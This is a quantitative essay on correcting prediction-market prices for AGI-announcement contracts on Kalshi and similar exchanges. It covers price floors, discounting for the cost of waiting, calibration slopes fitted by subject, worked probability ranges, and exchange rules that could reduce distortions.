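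A common way to estimate AGI dates after the last rung is to assume that the yearly chance stays constant from there. The result then depends on the difference between two rungs, which is among the least reliable numbers in a ladder. PredictMarketCap's March prices were 56% before 2029, 57% before 2030 and 62% before 2031. The chance of AGI in 2029, if it hasn't arrived earlier, is therefore one point out of the remaining 44, or 2.3%. For 2030 it is five out of 43, or 11.6%. Carrying the 2029 rate forward puts the average date in the late tail in the mid-2070s, while the 2030 rate puts it around 2039, a 35-year difference that comes from a few cents on one thinly traded contract.

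Adding contracts with later deadlines would help. Suppose Kalshi added one on an announcement before 2050, the true chance was 95%, and an announcement, if it came, would take five years on average. With Yes paid on announcement and 3.25% interest, the midpoint would be about 94 cents, so the quoted chance of 2050 or later would be 6% instead of 5%. Without interest, it would be 12%. Even the 12% quote would provide more information about the 2030s and 2040s than the present contracts, which provide none.

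## Can the distortion be corrected?

The distortion can be partly corrected. The order book, the time left and an assumed interest rate are enough to undo most of the effect of price steps and waiting costs. Correcting for overpaying also requires a record of how similar contracts turned out, and AGI contracts barely have one. A careful correction therefore produces a range, which is roughly 10% to 15% for Kalshi's April 2026 quotes on an AGI announcement by any company before 2027.

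### Prices at the floor

When a contract has an ask of one tick and no bid, the best reading is a range from zero to one tick. With one-cent ticks, that means a probability between 0% and 1%, and the midpoint of 0.5% is no more likely to be right than 0.1% or 0.9%.

If several contracts on the same event, each with a different deadline, are at the price floor, each gets the same range of possible true probabilities, and the true probability can't fall from one deadline to the next.

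### Removing the cost of waiting

For a price above the floor, the midpoint formula turns the midpoint *m* into a probability:

*p* = 1/2 + (*m* − 1/2) / *D*

The weak point of this correction is the interest rate used to calculate *D*, because nobody observes what return traders demand. It is therefore sensible to try several rates. Each rate in the table is what a trader could earn elsewhere minus any interest the exchange pays on positions. The last three rows use midpoints from the any-company ladder on April 21, 2026.

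| Midpoint and time left | 0% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents, 1 year | 3.0% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% | below zero |
| 13.5 cents, 255 days | 13.5% | 13.0% | 12.5% | 11.9% | 11.4% |
| 46 cents, 1.7 years | 46.0% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.6% | 45.4% |
| 63.5 cents, 4.7 years | 63.5% | 64.8% | 66.3% | 67.9% | 69.7% |

The interest rate hardly matters for contracts priced near 50 cents. It matters much more for the 3-cent contract, where each extra percentage point of interest lowers the corrected probability by about half a percentage point. If that contract had three years left instead of one, any interest rate above 2.1% would make the corrected probability negative.

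A negative answer doesn't mean the event is impossible. It means the price is below the middle of the no-trade range, so the formula's assumption has failed. It is safer to ask which beliefs would leave a trader with no reason to accept either quote. If *F* is the taker's fee per contract, those beliefs run from

1 − (1 − bid + *F*) / *D*

to

(ask + *F*) / *D*

Ignoring the spread and the fee, a price of 3 cents with a year left and an interest rate of 4% is consistent with any probability from 0% to 3.1%. If Yes pays on the day of the announcement, the upper limit has to be calculated with the discount factor for that earlier payout.

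Discounting does improve real prices, as Gebele and Matthes found for near-certain contracts on Polymarket.

### Recalibrating from past outcomes

Recalibration skips the causes. An analyst collects old prices and outcomes, fits a curve that turns one into the other, and applies the curve to a new price. The usual curve is logistic:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *c* is the price, and each logarithm is the log odds of the number inside it. The intercept *a* raises or lowers all the probabilities together. The slope *b* is how much the log odds of the outcome change when the log odds of the price increase by one. If *a* is zero, a slope above 1 again means that prices were too close to 50 cents.

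The formula is easier to follow in odds. A price of 3 cents means odds of about 1 to 32. With a slope of 2 and no intercept, the true odds are the square of the market odds, about 1 to 1,045, which is a probability of about 0.1%.

A probit curve does the same job with the normal distribution in place of log odds, where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value:

*p* = Φ(*a* + *b* × Φ⁻¹(*c*))

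The logistic and probit curves can give the same correction at ordinary prices but different ones for longshots. A logistic slope of 1.73 and a probit slope of 1.69 both turn a price of 30 cents into a probability of 18.8%. At 3 cents, the logistic curve gives 0.24% and the probit curve gives 0.07%. The gap is less than a fifth of a percentage point, but the logistic figure is more than three times the probit figure, and data from prices around 30 cents can't show which curve is right.

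### Le's slopes by subject and time

Le's *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* has the most detailed set of slopes for Kalshi and Polymarket. It covers 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts up to the end of 2025. Le sorted Kalshi trades by six subjects, nine ranges of time to closing and four trade sizes, and fitted a logistic curve to each of the 216 combinations. The table shows slopes for all trade sizes together. The last column is calculated from the Kalshi slope for trades made more than a month before closing, with the intercept set to zero.

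| Subject | Kalshi, 24–48 hours | Kalshi, 1 week to 1 month | Kalshi, over 1 month | Polymarket, over 1 month | 3 cents becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 1.08 | 0.2% |
| Sports | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 1.34 | 0.2% |
| Crypto | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 1.07 | 0.9% |
| Weather | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 | | 0.8% |
| Finance | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 | | 1.5% |
| Entertainment | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 | | 3.4% |

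Political prices were too close to 50 cents at nearly every length of time before closing. At a slope of 1.83, a political contract at 70 cents has a true probability of about 83%. The result doesn't depend on the logistic curve. When Le fitted a curve that only had to rise with the price, the estimated probability for a 75-cent contract was 88.6% in politics and 69.1% in weather.

Long-lived contracts might differ from short-lived ones in other ways, so Le also followed 2,859 contracts that traded in each of four periods. Among these, the political slope was 1.34 in the last day and 1.63 more than a month out, and the sports slopes for the same periods were 0.89 and 1.37. Some of the error therefore comes from the time remaining, as expected from waiting costs.

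Trade size mattered too, though mainly in Kalshi's political markets. The slope there was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100, which is odd if big traders know more. The gap was smaller on Polymarket, and could be due to chance once Le allowed for trades in the same market sharing an outcome.

The large number of trades makes these slopes look much more precise than they are, because all trades on one election depend on one result. Allowing for this made the standard errors roughly 50 times larger. In a model that took this uncertainty into account, about half of the variation between slopes was noise. A rough adjustment is to move the Kalshi politics slope of 1.73 halfway to the six-subject average, which gives 1.56. A price of 3 cents then corresponds to a probability of 0.4% instead of 0.2%.

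The intercept can also matter. It averaged almost zero in politics but was as large as 0.5 in some combinations, and an intercept of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1.65.

### Can AGI contracts borrow a slope?

No category in Le's table fits AGI. Kalshi's AGI ladders could be classed as politics, because both depend on what a few people decide to announce, or as finance, because both concern companies. Technology launches on Polymarket went into a large leftover category that Le did not analyze by subject. Borrowing a slope for AGI would require predicting it from other subjects, and when Le tried to predict one subject's slopes from the other five, the predictions were poor.

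Even politics is too broad a category for a single correction. Slopes for contracts about the Trump administration ranged from 0.54 to 1.64 depending on the time left, while those for governors' races ranged from 1.19 to 4.02. Correcting with a slope above 1 would also make prices less accurate wherever longshots are too cheap, as in the baseball and hockey betting that Moshrefi mentions.

The category "more than a month" also covers very different waits. In Kalshi's political markets, the median trade of two to ten contracts took place about two months before closing, while the last rung of the any-company ladder was 56 months from closing. And Le fitted the curves only to prices between 5 and 95 cents, so every figure in the last column of the table is an extrapolation.

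It will be a long time before AGI contracts provide enough data to estimate their own calibration slope. Showing that AGI contracts priced at 3 cents pay out less than 3% of the time would take at least 99 independent contracts at the usual 5% significance level, even if every one expired worthless. A whole ladder of contracts with different deadlines counts as little more than one. More data may not be enough either. Qiu and Qiu found no statistically significant gain from recalibrating Polymarket's weather markets.

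A slope between 1 and 1.75 seems plausible for AGI contracts, and the evidence doesn't narrow that range much further. Trades in these contracts are small, which is one reason to favor the lower half of the range.

### Counting one error twice

A slope measured a month or more before payout already includes the cost of waiting, so anyone who removes that cost first and then applies the full slope will correct part of the error twice. Before October 2024, Kalshi paid no interest on positions, which made waiting cost more, and some of the Kalshi trades in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* date from that period.

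The mistake can change the answer more for a late date than for an early one. The last rung of the any-company ladder has a midpoint of 63.5 cents, which a slope of 1.73 converts to a 72.3% chance of an announcement before 2031. Correcting for lock-up at 4% before applying the slope raises that to 76.3%, which lowers the chance of no announcement before 2031 by another four points. For the contract on an announcement before 2027, the same mistake only lowers the answer from 3.9% to 3.3%.

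An analyst can avoid this either by using only a long-run slope or by correcting for lock-up and then subtracting a bias measured close to payout, when waiting costs almost nothing. The line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to the last ten days of Kalshi trading is one such measure. With enough settled contracts, it would be better still to discount the old prices before fitting the slope, so that the slope measured only the bias that lock-up doesn't explain.

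### From quotes to a range

The table starts from the April 21 quotes for three deadlines in Kalshi's any-company ladder. It puts the cost of waiting at 0.75% a year, after interest.

| Announcement before | Bid and ask | After fees and waiting | Also allowing for overpaying | Long-run slopes instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 13–14¢ | 11.7–14.9% | 10.5–14.9% | 3.5–14.9% |
| 2028 | 42–50¢ | 39.5–52.4% | 39.4–52.4% | 36.3–50.0% |
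| 2031 | 62–65¢ | 58.9–69.0% | 58.9–69.4% | 61.5–74.6% |

The third column is calculated from the two formulas for a trader's range, including Kalshi's taker fee. For the 2027 contract, *D* is 0.995 and the fee at a price of 13 cents is 0.8 cents, so the lower end of the range is 1 − 0.878/0.995, or 11.7%.

The fourth column widens each range by the pricing error that Bürgi and colleagues found at its midpoint, which is 1.3 points for 2027 and less than half a point for the others. It widens the range rather than shifting it because AGI contracts may not share the bias. The last column applies slopes from 0.96 to 1.74 to the original bid and ask. These are the lowest and highest slopes in Le's Kalshi data for contracts more than a month from resolution.

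The low end of 3.5% for 2027 is hard to believe, since anyone who believed it could have expected to earn about 10% in under nine months by buying No. The fourth column therefore seems the better guide to the early tail, with the last column as an outer limit. The two methods are closer for the late tail, where one gives 31% to 41% and the other gives 25% to 38%.

The ladder also gives only wide ranges for single periods. Based on the fourth column, the chance of an announcement is between 24% and 42% for 2027 and between 7% and 30% for 2028 through 2030.

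The calculation assumes that both sides are paid at the deadline. If Yes pays on announcement, the top of the last range falls by about 1.5 percentage points. Interest on positions has a larger effect. Without it, the same quotes and a 4% interest rate would give a 2031 range of 52% to 71% in the third column, even with early payment.

A single corrected curve would hide how much the result depends on the choice of slope. The average slope for trades more than a month out, 1.32, turns the three midpoints into 7.9%, 44.7% and 67.5%. But the same quotes give 3.9% for the first date if AGI is assumed to resemble politics, and 14.4% if it is assumed to resemble entertainment.

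A rising correction curve also preserves the order of prices, so it can't fix PredictMarketCap's March quotes, which were higher for the April 2028 deadline than for the July one. Using a range for each deadline can resolve the inconsistency if the ranges overlap enough to contain a set of probabilities that never falls from one deadline to the next.

### Missing information

All these methods assume that prices contain information about the outcome, but prices in a new market with years to run may contain very little.

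*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, an analysis of settled yes-or-no markets on the play-money site, compared prices three days after a market opened, halfway through its life and three days before it settled. It left out markets that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders. The early prices overstated the chance of Yes by about 8 points on average, the halfway prices by 6 and the late ones by 1. Much of the overstatement may come from about 6,000 markets on people's New Year's resolutions for 2024, only 16% of which ended in Yes.

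The more important result concerns skill. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. The analysis compared it with the score of someone who gave every market in a group the group's base rate, meaning the share that ended in Yes:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (base rate × (1 − base rate))

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who knows only the base rate scores 0. Markets that settled about a year after opening had early scores close to 0. Markets on AI topics scored somewhat better across all lifespans.

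| Manifold topic | Markets | Base rate | Early skill | Halfway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 32% | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 37% | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24% | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

These numbers may be unreliable. A commenter pointed out that the filters used facts nobody knew at the time of the forecast, such as how long a market would last and how many traders it would attract. The author agreed and planned to withdraw the post while looking for a fix. A market on whether an event will happen by a certain date often settles early because the event has happened, so sorting markets by how long they lasted partly sorts them by outcome. The base rate was also known only afterward, which makes the early traders look worse than they were.

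Even so, the analysis illustrates a limit on recalibration. If prices are unrelated to outcomes, the best slope is zero, and the logistic formula assigns every contract the base rate, but an announcement of AGI has no base rate. Making the prices more extreme would make them less accurate. For example, a slope of 1.74 turns 30 cents into 18.6%, but if 37% of contracts pay out regardless of price, the error grows from 7 percentage points to 18.

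AGI ladders that have traded for months with real money are probably more informative than a three-day-old Manifold market, but measuring how much more would require many settled contracts of the same kind.

### Which exchange rules would help

In the worked ladder, the largest error an exchange could reduce is the eight-cent spread on the 2028 contract, which accounts for more than half of that contract's range. Paying people to post offers on distant deadlines would help more with this than smaller ticks would. Smaller ticks matter mainly in the last weeks before a deadline, and they reduce the error by less than a percentage point.

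Interest on positions would do more to reduce the cost of waiting if Kalshi also paid it to traders abroad and those with small balances.

An exchange could also immediately pay out the dollar guaranteed to anyone who holds Yes on a later deadline and No on an earlier one. At the April OpenAI prices, a bet on 2027 alone would then tie up 11 cents instead of $1.11. If a later deadline were priced below an earlier one, traders could correct the prices without waiting years for a three-cent profit.

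Overpaying is harder to fix with rules. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* considers position limits and higher fees for large trades in political markets, but doesn't recommend either, because large trades may also carry information. It more modestly suggests that exchanges display how accurate their past prices were for each subject and length of time. Kalshi would have almost nothing to display for AGI contracts yet.
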